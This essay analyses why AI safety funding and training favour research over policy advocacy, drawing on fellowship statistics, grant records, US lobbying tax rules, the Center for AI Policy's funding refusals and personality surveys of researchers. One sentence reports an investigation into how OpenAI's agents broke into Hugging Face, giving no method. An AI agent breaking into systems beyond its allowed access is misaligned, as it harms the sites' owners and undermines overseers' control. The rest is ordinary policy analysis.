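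This argument assumes that research only multiplies the effect of advocacy, but some jobs need more supporting staff than front-line staff. A hospital, for example, employs far more nurses, technicians and laboratory staff than surgeons. If an advocate needed the work of three analysts to have anything worth saying, three to one would be the right ratio. His own experience suggests that advocates don't yet need nearly that much research. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers, and the following April a member's district office director asked him for something that would explain what a data centre is. Explaining these things takes no new research. An office that already knows the basics and wants to write a liability rule may need some.

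Advocacy can also run out of people to persuade, and he concedes that extra core workers add steadily only until they saturate the field. The head of CeSIA estimates that a few hundred officials and advisers matter. If the number were 300, each advocate already in post would have five or six of them to persuade. There might still be too few advocates if officials have to hear the same message from several independent people, but any shortage is not obviously as severe as that of a building site with one carpenter.

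Some research needs no advocate, because regulators and companies can adopt a good test for dangerous capabilities on their own. In his scheme, writing industry standards may count as changing incentives directly, so a researcher who gives a standards committee a working test is one step from the goal rather than four.

The building-site analogy is weakest on direction, because a building crew knows it wants houses, while Open Philanthropy spent years doubting whether tighter AI regulation would do good or harm. If a policy might backfire, extra advocates could make the damage larger. He answers that almost any AI policy would be better than letting companies carry on as they are. Whether someone who accepts the head count should want many more advocates therefore depends on whether they agree with him or share the old doubt.

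### How people get in

Training places, unlike staff lists, show who the field is preparing for the next few years. In 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective pre-university fellowship, surveyed the routes into AI safety after failing for six months to find one for himself. He found more than 20 full-time fellowships but knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. He spent about 30 hours on the work and spoke to people who run organisations in the field, most of whom agreed with him. He also cites a survey in which 25 leaders ranked management and communication skills above research.

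His explanation starts with research fellowships, which accept fewer than one applicant in twenty and select for research ability. Someone at the 94th percentile for research just misses a place, though she might be at the 99th for government work. Someone slightly better at research gets in, stays in the field, and may end up doing policy or running an organisation, even though research is their best skill.

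The scoring of applicants to MATS, a prestigious fellowship that pairs fellows with mentors at AI companies and research groups, supports this. Its empirical track gives 50 per cent of the marks to research skills, 35 per cent to technical execution and 15 per cent to soft skills (MATS 2026). These weights are sensible for choosing people for laboratory work, and are a problem only if the field also finds its lobbyists and directors through the fellowship.

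The Non-Trivial graduate thinks the fellowships also influence people who never get in. When nearly every programme newcomers see is for researchers, they assume research is the way to contribute, and they apply again instead of writing to an advocacy group to ask for work. Fellowships receive thousands of applications a year, while very few people write to advocacy groups in this way.

Employers may also favour researchers when hiring managers. Suppose two people apply to manage a team. One did a research fellowship, became a researcher and was promoted to managing others. The other has a business degree and years of experience as a manager in a technology company, and discovered AI safety halfway through her career. Many employers would probably see the researcher as more committed to the mission because of the fellowship, even though it was just the normal next step in a research career.

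A reader with long experience of hiring replied that he would choose the researcher too, for a different reason. He said he had taught technical people to manage adequately, but he couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. He rarely found it hard to tell whether a candidate cared about the mission, though he conceded that it helps a fellowship's graduates if the person reading their applications knows what the fellowship involves. Of four people he had hired who looked less committed on paper, he thought his team might have passed over two or three if the person reading their applications had not recognised what made them stand out. A mathematician who had been a civil servant agreed that the teaching works in only one direction, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an organisation in the movement, all of whom dropped out.

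This is a good reply about managers of technical teams, but it is much less convincing about lobbyists, who need to know how a committee works and whom its chair listens to. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* reports that several participants held the opposite view. They thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years or decades to build. Neither side has tested its claim on a group of people. However, one employer, interviewed in 2026 for a study of experienced professionals trying to enter the field, found that candidates with impressive operations CVs performed surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background performed very well.

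### The 2026 figures

Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven other programmes will train about 300 journalists, communicators, founders, university organisers and policy staff for Washington and Brussels. That is roughly seven or eight research places for every non-research place. Kairos and Constellation published the figures while advertising a residency to fill the gap, which is a reason for some caution, but they named every programme they counted.

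Here too, the result depends on whether governance programmes count as research or action. Żurek identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy jobs, with graduates probably in the mid-hundreds each year. Kairos and Constellation classify several of these, such as GovAI's, as research. Neither count covers what fellows do afterwards, so a GovAI fellow who writes a paper and then takes a job in a ministry would not be recorded as moving from research into action.

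Applicant numbers are better evidence about causes. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified candidates, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements, which include a good knowledge of AI safety. If people avoided non-research work because the jobs were insecure or low in status, we would expect few applications. Instead, employers receive many and reject nearly all of them because the applicants lack a background that research fellowships supply. This fits the idea that the field admits people on research ability better than the idea that everyone in it is choosing a safe career. But able people could still be avoiding these jobs for career reasons while weaker candidates apply in large numbers.

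Most of these vacancies are for programme managers, operations staff and people who build up the field. They show a shortage of people to run organisations, which is one kind of action, but give little evidence of whether lobbyists are scarce too. Żurek found almost no current public information on what governance employers need, although some unpublished data suggested they need experienced political operators.

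### What becomes of the fellows

MATS has trained more than 500 people and reports that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 now work directly on AI safety or security. Another 2025 study by the Non-Trivial graduate, based on over 600 profiles of former fellows from nine programmes, also suggested a share of about 80 per cent. He judged quickly and by eye who counted as working in the field, and Żurek suspects that the true share across all such fellowships is lower.

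Neither figure separates research from action. Most MATS alumni probably do research, judging by the employers it names, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, RAND, Redwood Research and METR. But MATS also says that a tenth of the pre-2025 group co-founded start-ups that are still active, so research training does not stop people from building institutions. These tend to be research groups, such as Apollo Research and Timaeus, and a training programme that wanted to produce advocacy groups would probably have to look for different founders. MATS opened a track for "entrepreneurial generalists" in autumn 2026.

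Fellows gain a credential as well as skills. In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, 32 respondents said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills and 30 by strengthening their CVs, while 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The 123 respondents chose to answer and were probably the more successful alumni. Still, the credential gives people whose talents lie elsewhere a reason to do a research fellowship.

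The most important question here is whether the fellowships turn people into researchers or merely select those who would have become researchers anyway, and the programmes have not tried to answer it. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. She points out that 30 per cent of the alumni MATS surveyed would have taken part without a stipend, and such people might well have entered the field on their own. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers faster, not to recruit only those who would otherwise never have entered them.

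Kairos and Constellation make the stronger claim that research fellowships steer people who are open to several careers into research, though they call their evidence anecdotal. Thomas-Walters has proposed a study that could test this by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for some 120 places in summer 2026, so it has plenty of near-misses to follow, but most programmes are so small that they would have to pool their data. She would record whether people work on AI safety 18 months later. Also recording whether they do research or action would take almost no extra work. If the near-misses went into advocacy more often than the people who got in, the fellowships would be drawing potential advocates into research.

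## Grant records and the reasons funders give

Grant records are a more direct sign of what funders want than counts of staff and training places, but they are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some grants, Longview Philanthropy names few of the groups its donors support, and some funders warn that they might not publish political grants. Public records therefore probably understate funding for advocacy.

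### How the money divides

| Funder | Estimated AI safety giving per year | Known gifts to 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (2025) | $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (2025) | None published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (2025) | Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode |
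| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million | None found |
| Future of Life Institute | No comparable estimate | Encode; it also has its own 501(c)(4) arm |

The dollar estimates come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and the last column comes mostly from a 2025 review of public grant lists by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy. The Coefficient Giving estimate adds up public grants from two of its funds, so private grants would raise it. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the organisation's giving to all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, which would make AI about two-fifths of the total.

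The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects, and has not reported its payouts for a long time. It is closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes its replacement, which will back early projects quickly and expects most of them to achieve little.

The former employee found that less than 2 per cent of publicly listed AI safety money went to direct advocacy, meaning mostly lobbying by 501(c)(4) groups. With private gifts included, the likely range was 1 to 15 per cent. Someone familiar with the funding suggested 2.5 per cent as a best guess, which would be about $20 million a year if the field receives $800 million. The Bulletin's 2025 figures total only about $550 million, which would reduce the estimate to about $14 million.

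These figures leave out advocacy by ordinary charities, and searches of grant lists can also miss it. In 2026 another critic looked through 158 grants that Coefficient Giving featured for 2025 and found only three for policy work, none to a group that could lobby freely. A reader quickly named five more, each above $1 million, including one to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks and one to a centre that supports journalists who cover AI. The critic conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method, but still knew of no large 501(c)(4) grant that year.

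The same critic contrasts the small sums for lobbying with four large awards from Coefficient Giving. Redwood Research received $36.6 million, the MATS fellowship nearly $40 million and BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses, $25.6 million. The research group FAR.AI received $28.7 million over three years, or less than $10 million a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a copy of the grant record. The four awards total about $131 million, a third of the Bulletin's annual figure for Coefficient Giving.

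Half of that money pays for training rather than research. Even the grant to FAR.AI includes a fellowship programme and a governance team. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood used its staff's technical skill in a way that matters to regulators when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These awards are still large compared with the $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the only large 501(c)(4) grant in AI that critics have found in the funder's records.

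Open Philanthropy's funding for some research has also fallen. In 2024, someone sorted its technical safety grants by title and found $28 million for the year so far, 68 per cent of it for testing and benchmarking AI models. Without those grants, technical funding had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. The same person complained that the field was paying to measure dangerous systems instead of making them safe. Sorting by title produces some errors, but mislabelled grants are unlikely to explain a drop of more than 80 per cent. Such a large cut would be odd if the funder simply liked research.

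### The same funder in other causes

Open Philanthropy has funded plenty of advocacy on other subjects. It backed farm-animal groups that campaigned for food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and housing groups such as California YIMBY, which lobbies for looser building rules. So it does not dislike advocacy in general, and it knows how to fund it legally.

It has also funded some AI advocacy. Besides the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it supported policy advocacy in Australia by Good Ancestors, a group based there. *Change agents*, Forbes India's profile of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, says the couple's AI grants are meant to influence companies through research, "policy advocacy and even lobbying".

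One possible reason AI gets a smaller share of advocacy than hens or housing do is that its goal is less clear. Hardly anyone who cares about hens doubts that they are better off out of cages, whereas Open Philanthropy spent years unsure whether tighter AI regulation would help. Results are also easier to see in hen campaigns, because a supermarket either signs a pledge or doesn't. In the multitask model, this would justify stronger rewards for hen campaigners than for AI lobbyists.

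Staff may matter as well. Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm-animal programme, came from the Humane Society of the United States, so an experienced advocate was choosing which campaigns to fund. The comparison across causes is therefore evidence against the theory that grantmakers dislike advocacy in general, but it is consistent with the theory that they fund what they understand.

AI policy also raises a partisan problem for Open Philanthropy. In late 2024 the head of its AI governance team said its main donor, Good Ventures, did not consider itself the right backer for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said his team referred such groups to other donors and was short of good proposals rather than money. A critic replied that those donors turned down most referrals and that Good Ventures provided about 95 per cent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. The team head disputed the 95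 per cent figure.

The 95 per cent figure looks out of date by 2025. Berger reports that other donors gave over $200 million that year, roughly a fifth of the total and more than twice what they gave the year before. His figure covers every cause, though, so it doesn't show how much went to conservative groups working on AI. It also includes money that donors might have given without advice, which the critic wanted to leave out.

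### A census of grantmakers

The former head of the Center for AI Policy thinks the tilt towards research starts with the people who evaluate proposals. In 2025 he looked up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund on LinkedIn and the funders' websites. He counted someone as an advocacy expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had spent some of that time persuading people to adopt a political position.

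He found one clear expert, five close calls and ten people with a little political experience, such as internships. He counted each close call as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one:

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

He also found 15 people whose background was mainly in research. He added half of each close call, because those people had done research too, and half of three of the people with a little political experience:

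15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

Dividing 19 by 5 gives 3.8 researchers per advocacy expert. He chose the weights using his own judgement, and other reasonable choices would change the ratio substantially.

| Way of counting | Researchers | Advocacy experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| His weights | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Clear cases only | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Leave out people with only a little political experience | 17.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
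| Treat close calls as full advocates and not as researchers | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 |

Researchers outnumber advocates every time, so his description of the staff is probably right, but that does not show the staff are biased. A funder that had decided for good reasons to concentrate on research would hire people who can judge research and end up with the same staff. The ratio is also almost the same as the 3.6 he found among people working on AI governance in the United States, so a funder that picked its staff from that group at random would have a similar ratio.

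The census also leaves out the political experts whom funders consult. He replies that many of them are junior, often first-time congressional fellows, and that a grantmaker can ignore a consultant without consequence, whereas overruling a manager may damage her career. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from private conversations.

He argues that there is no good reason to prefer research, and concludes that the preference must come from the grantmakers' personalities and friendships. Anyone who thinks uncertainty about which policies help is a good reason to prefer research will not accept that conclusion, whatever the census shows.

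Friendships could still play some part. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that relying on a network of trusted contacts could leave an insulated group reinforcing one another's views. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described norms under which evaluators always step aside when the applicant is a romantic partner, very likely when it is a colleague or housemate, and probably when it is a close friend. For other relationships, they normally just disclose the connection. Researchers who know each other through their work could therefore often judge each other's proposals, while few lobbyists would have such a contact among the evaluators.

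The Survival and Flourishing Fund's record is some evidence for his theory. He rates the fund's political expertise above average, and it has backed more 501(c)(4) groups than any other funder in the table. But its donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants legal limits on AI, so the fund might have backed those groups whoever evaluated them.

Others suspect a financial motive. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India put the stake at an estimated $500 million in November 2025. By then he and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Chen, who founded the grants platform Manifund, writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Tallinn probably has a financial stake in AI companies too. Since Tallinn has still paid for advocacy, such a stake does not by itself explain why the larger funder has paid for so little.

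Hiring offers a better test of the theory that staff backgrounds shape grants. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, hired a grantmaker with real political experience in April 2025, and the Bulletin reported in 2026 that it was recruiting for AI policy posts in Washington. If lobbying groups start winning grants from these new staff while the funder's views on policy stay the same, the theory will look much stronger.

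### Not knowing which goals help

Luke Muehlhauser set out the funder's case in Open Philanthropy's 2020 *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which begins with a success from another field. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed with the senators' staff to draft a law that funded a programme to dismantle the weapons. By 2013, the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

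Muehlhauser tells the story to show that philanthropy can help to reduce catastrophic risks, but it also shows a division of labour that the critics would recognise. The foundations paid for the research and also arranged for its authors to meet two senators, and one of the authors helped write the bill. Nunn's and Lugar's staff were already working on a similar scheme, so they were looking for something like the study when it reached them.

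Muehlhauser says it is hard to tell which goals would help in AI, a problem he calls sign uncertainty. He gives the example of a $1 million grant that has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each.

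The possibility of harm can therefore rule out a grant that is much more likely to help than to do harm. If a funder requires at least 35 units per $1 million, a grant with a 40 per cent chance of success falls short when its chance of doing equal harm is more than 5 per cent. Muehlhauser points out that a funder looking for rare, large successes can accept many grants that do nothing, but far fewer that do damage. Research that fails usually has no effect rather than a harmful one.

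The 37 grants he lists from 2015 to 2020 fit this reasoning. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the money in 22 of them went to AI governance. The recipients are mostly universities, think tanks and individual researchers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Future of Life Institute are the main recipients known for campaigning. He says the funder would support advocacy for goals it had come to trust, such as better methods for making sure advanced AI systems are reliable.

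The list also includes OpenAI. According to Forbes India, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave its non-profit $30 million in 2017. OpenAI has since become a leading company in the race to build more capable AI, and the grant's effect on catastrophic risk is at least as doubtful as a lobbying campaign's would have been. Muehlhauser accepts that it can also be unclear whether a research grant helps or harms, but says he meets this problem more often in governance. A funder that worries about a bill backfiring should have the same worry about funding a laboratory.

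By late 2024 the funder had changed its view of policy, but not its view of where most of its money should go. The head of its AI governance team wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks and that substantial regulation was needed. But he said most of the funding still went to training people and producing basic knowledge, because the funder remained unsure which risks were worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. Some of its grantees were advocating policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

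These positions are compatible, since someone can be sure that regulation is needed and unsure which kind. But the longer a funder holds both, the more reason its critics have to ask what further research would settle which kind. The former head of the Center for AI Policy lists eleven policies that academics had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to decision-makers. He considers at least some of them harmless, and if he is right, uncertainty about other policies is no reason to neglect those.

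Advocacy for a good policy can also backfire, by tying AI safety to one party or by getting a flawed version passed. Flawed laws last, because Congress has fully repealed less than one law per two-year term on average. Weak lobbyists can use up officials' patience. The former head of the Center for AI Policy estimates that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one bad meeting uses up most of that time.

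His former employee responds to each of these worries. A bill can include an expiry date. Groups can build relationships with both parties, and AI will become a political issue whether or not safety advocates get involved. Meetings may also create interest instead of using it up. Representative Bill Foster spoke at one of the group's events and has since attended others on AI safety, though he is one case and may have been interested already. Still, the answers about expiry dates and AI becoming political anyway are good enough that the risk of backfire should make funders choosy about which advocates they support, rather than reluctant to support any.

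### What US tax law allows

Tax law is an obstacle, although a smaller one than people sometimes suggest. A 501(c)(3) charity may not take part in election campaigns, but if it opts for a test based on spending, it can use 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of expenditure for lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million a year.

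A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore lobby with

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

No more than a quarter of that lobbying limit can be spent urging the public to contact legislators. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) and one of the field's best-known lobbying groups, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. A medium-sized think tank could spend nearly as much without changing its tax status. Briefings and most policy reports don't count towards the limit as long as they avoid backing or opposing particular legislation.

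Private foundations can avoid the penalty tax on lobbying by giving general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limit. They can also give to a 501(c)(4) for purposes other than lobbying, but must monitor how the group uses the money, and many prefer to avoid the paperwork. Donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which people recommend gifts) and companies that match their employees' donations often exclude 501(c)(4) groups too. The former employee estimates that these exclusions close off about 38 per cent of American giving.

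For individual donors, how much the lost deduction matters depends on their income and the size of the gift. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity in 2026. Under new rules, she cannot deduct the first $25,000 of the gift (0.5 per cent of her income), and the remaining $975,000 saves her at most 35 per cent in federal tax, or $341,250. With the full saving, the gift costs her $658,750. For that cost she could give only $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), so each dollar there would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the gift to the charity.

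For smaller donors the difference can disappear. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction anyway, because the gift does not exceed 0.5 per cent of her income. State taxes and gifts of shares change this calculation.

Tuna and Moskovitz could give through their foundation or from personal wealth. Forbes India reported in late 2025 that the foundation held about $10 billion and that Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own. The foundation rules don't apply to his personal fortune, so the law makes lobbying more expensive for him but doesn't prevent him from paying for it.

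One donor who has studied the field says that nearly all advocacy groups with charitable status are short of money too, including PauseAI and Palisade Research. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that tax is not the main obstacle and that many funders are wary of public advocacy about catastrophic risk whatever the recipient's tax status.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy opened in 2023 to lobby Congress for laws that would substantially reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Its main proposal was a licensing system for powerful AI models, with independent audits, liability rules and government emergency powers. It also drafted less ambitious bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and companies' safety plans. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides and ran eight briefings, which drew more than 150 aides.

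A former employee of the group says that three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including changes that gave a safety office more powers. Three more offices quoted its endorsements when they announced their bills. The employee does not claim that this reduced risk, and says nobody knows how much the group achieved, because most of its work was meant to build relationships for later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group, but in 2025 the group ran out of money. At least eight funders and individual donors declined to fund it, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. The group's head published some of their replies. Longview told him that the group was doing good work but that its donors had more promising opportunities in AI policy than they could fund. Macroscopic gave no reason.

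Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed answer. It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and said the group's lobbying record was better than expected but still not strong enough. It also said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, because political sensitivities and worse tax treatment make money for them scarce. It added that several advocacy organisations were doing great work by then, and that there were not enough donors to fund them all.

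Open Philanthropy's reasoning differed from that of 2020. It said that this group was not good enough at lobbying and that there was little money for lobbyists, not that it was unsure whether the group's policies would help. It was partly responsible for the shortage of money, since it was the field's largest funder and had put far more into research and training. For this decision at least, the evidence favours explanations based on the group's quality and funders' constraints over the deliberate-strategy explanation.

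Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had other objections. One thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. Another feared that the group was conflating the danger of unreliable AI with the danger of AI killing everyone, and would sacrifice honesty to gain influence. The group's head pointed to three recent articles that spoke openly about extinction, and got no direct reply. The fund had illustrated its managers' general views with example portfolios. Most of the twenty hypothetical grants in them related to research, and none was for direct political advocacy.

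He complains most about procedure. He used to help counties award homelessness grants using a published scoring sheet, with points for results such as getting clients into health insurance. The AI funders gave him no scores and no targets, so he says he could not know how many meetings or amended bills would have been enough. The Long-Term Future Fund does score each proposal from −5 to +5, but each score is an overall judgement. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria but applies them "holistically".

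Grantmakers answered that advocates would chase whatever funders measured, for example by booking hundreds of meetings with aides who do not matter. One grantmaker had earlier proposed rating every project in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. Grantmakers are also short of time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications even after working well beyond the required hours, so he had to use rules of thumb.

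Loose procedures leave room for a bias towards familiar work, but they do not show that the decision was wrong, and the group's own staff describe its weaknesses. Two founding members left early. One of them, a co-founder, left in spring 2024 because, according to the group's head, he had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and writing. The former employee says the group hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked a clear direction. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee came to think these mistakes mattered more than they had first seemed, though nobody in those conversations argued that the group had done harm overall.

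Funders may also have known things that they could not publish, as an AI researcher pointed out when the group appealed for money online. People who think badly of an organisation often want to stay anonymous, and a funder that repeats their criticism in public makes enemies for little gain. Some funders had told the group that third parties did not think highly of it. A small donor who sees that every large funder has refused should therefore wonder what they know. The group's head replied that he would have accepted specific criticism, such as the names of people he had offended, but nobody gave him any.

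The refusals are stronger evidence against the group if the funders decided independently. Suppose a funder turns down 90 per cent of bad advocacy groups and 50 per cent of good ones. One refusal then moves an observer from even odds to a 64 per cent chance that the group is bad, and eight independent refusals would raise that to 99 per cent. But if seven funders had followed the eighth, or all eight had relied on the same few people in Washington, the chance would stay at 64 per cent. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the group that he was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people there.

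## Surveys of skills, priorities and personality

The former head of the Center for AI Policy blames grantmakers for the shortage of advocates, but he also doubts that most researchers would be good at the job. He writes that the best advocates are typically extroverts who enjoy getting to know large numbers of strangers and can quickly tell what those people feel. He thinks these traits are uncommon among people who have chosen to spend long hours alone, reading and writing. He uses this to argue that researchers' part-time advocacy achieves little, but the temperament of the people drawn to the field could also explain the shortage itself. If he is right, better pay or prestige for advocates would not help much, because few people in the field could do the work well.

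He gives no data. Existing surveys compare people in the field with the general public, but testing his claim would require comparing researchers with advocates.

### Are researchers introverts?

The most direct evidence is in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a 2024 report by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. The company posted questionnaires on LessWrong, a web forum used by many people in the field, and on a similar forum for effective altruists, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other causes took part. They answered questions about the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).

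The alignment researchers scored higher on extraversion than the general population, the opposite of what the former head of the Center for AI Policy would expect. The difference was statistically significant, though smaller than those in neuroticism, openness and conscientiousness.

This result is weak evidence, though. AE Studio took its scores for the general population from an earlier academic paper, whose sample seems to have been entirely Brazilian. AE Studio's volunteers may also be unusual. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher who runs larger surveys of effective altruists pointed out that the volunteers rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk. In his data, people who worked at effective altruist organisations rated AI risk and biosecurity highest. AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different questions.

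An earlier survey of effective altruists found less extraversion. In 2018, about 1,500 of them rated themselves from 1 to 7 on pairs of adjectives such as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet". Their average extraversion was 3.74, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Because the movement is younger and more male than the public, the analysts compared its members with people of the same age and sex. They then reported differences in conscientiousness and neuroticism, but not in extraversion.

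Even those differences were modest. Effective altruist men in their twenties were more conscientious than other men of their age by 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average) and less neurotic by 0.39. With a gap of 0.39, a randomly chosen man from the first group would be less neurotic than one from the second about 61 times in 100. AE Studio, by contrast, found effective altruists *more* neurotic than the public. Because the two surveys found differences in opposite directions, neither is much evidence about whether effective altruists are too shy to lobby.

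Studies of other professions give the introvert claim partial support. Gregory Feist's 1998 meta-analysis combined decades of personality studies to compare scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists. Creative people were on the whole more introverted, but they were also more self-confident, ambitious and dominant. Tests of extraversion usually combine enjoying company with being willing to push for what you want, so a scientist who dislikes socialising may still argue very well in a committee.

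Political activity does attract extroverts, but the political scientist Jeffery Mondak, in his 2010 book on personality and political behaviour, linked extraversion mainly to social activities, such as going to meetings and rallies, and much less to solitary ones, such as giving money. Lobbying is clearly social. Drafting a bill or writing a newspaper article also counts as action, but is closer to research.

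How much a difference in temperament would matter also depends on how outgoing an advocate has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers are half a standard deviation less extraverted than the public. The table shows how many of 200 researchers, roughly the number who work on AI governance in the United States, would be outgoing enough at different thresholds.

| An advocate must be more outgoing than | If researchers resemble the public | If researchers are half a standard deviation lower |
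|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent of the public | 100 | 62 |
| 80 per cent of the public | 40 | 18 |
| 90 per cent of the public | 20 | 7 |

If an advocate only has to be more outgoing than the average person, 62 researchers are suitable, enough to double the number of American advocates. If she has to be in the most outgoing tenth of people, seven are suitable, and the field would have to recruit elsewhere. Nobody has measured which requirement is realistic. The surveys do not establish that there is a substantial gap in extraversion or that only very outgoing people can do the job, and the introvert claim depends on both.

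### Caution, optimism and politics

Other traits may matter more than extraversion. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) found that fewer than 15 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed had a strong taste for risk. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, where they report this, is a later version of AE Studio's report that covers only those researchers. It gives no figure for the public, so the finding does not show that researchers are unusually cautious.

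If researchers are cautious, temperament and incentives would reinforce each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of reward, doubling the worker's dislike of risk lowers the rate from 0.67 to 0.50 for research and from 0.20 to 0.11 for advocacy. The funder would then get 4.5 times as much research as advocacy, instead of 3.3 times as much. So even if a survey found that researchers dislike risk, we couldn't conclude that temperament, rather than the insecurity of advocacy jobs, caused the imbalance, because a cautious person might happily become a lobbyist if the post were permanent.

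AE Studio compared people who led alignment organisations, about 18 per cent of its sample, with everyone else, which was the closest it came to comparing researchers with people who take action. The leaders were much more optimistic by temperament. Optimists may be more willing to start organisations, or pessimists may give up running them. Most of these leaders run research groups, though, so the comparison is better evidence about who builds institutions than about who lobbies.

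The most striking difference was political. Only four of the alignment researchers called themselves conservative, while about 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent. A group that wants to persuade Republican members of Congress will find few people in the field who share those members' outlook, however outgoing its staff are. Berg and colleagues suggest this could cause trouble as policy advocacy becomes a larger part of AI safety.

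The field may also lack people who are good with the public because it did not look for them. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety excluded the public by design for years, and discussion took place mainly between researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. This choice about whom to persuade would have left the field short of campaigners even if its members had been as sociable as anyone else.

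### What researchers think their colleagues value

AE Studio also asked respondents which single quality does most to make a person effective, and which quality they expected others in their community to name. Respondents greatly overestimated how many people named high intelligence, and underestimated how many named a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate or people skills.

In AE Studio's original report, effective altruists overestimated how much their community valued intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. That would mean, for example, that they expected half of their colleagues to choose intelligence when only a fifth did. Alignment researchers also overestimated how much their own community valued it, but by less. The later version gives 2.5 for alignment researchers as well, but the original is probably more reliable because it compares the two groups directly.

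This mistake could produce the selection that Schneider described, in which people avoid organisations where they do not expect to fit. Someone who is good with people but ordinary at mathematics might never apply to an AI safety group because she thinks it cares only about brilliance. The group would then conclude that nobody with her skills was interested. However, AE Studio surveyed people already in the field, and outsiders' impressions might differ.

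Respondents may also have been right about how their colleagues behave and wrong only about their survey answers. It is easy to tick a box for collaboration. If the same people then hire whoever solves the hardest puzzle, anyone who expects intelligence to count most is right about the field. An applicant could reasonably get the same impression from the low weight that MATS gives to soft skills.

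More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which papers alone cannot achieve, so their political views do not explain why they avoid action. Some may think others are better placed to campaign for it, and some may find research more enjoyable or more secure. AE Studio did not ask why people chose their jobs, which would have been more useful here than the personality tests.

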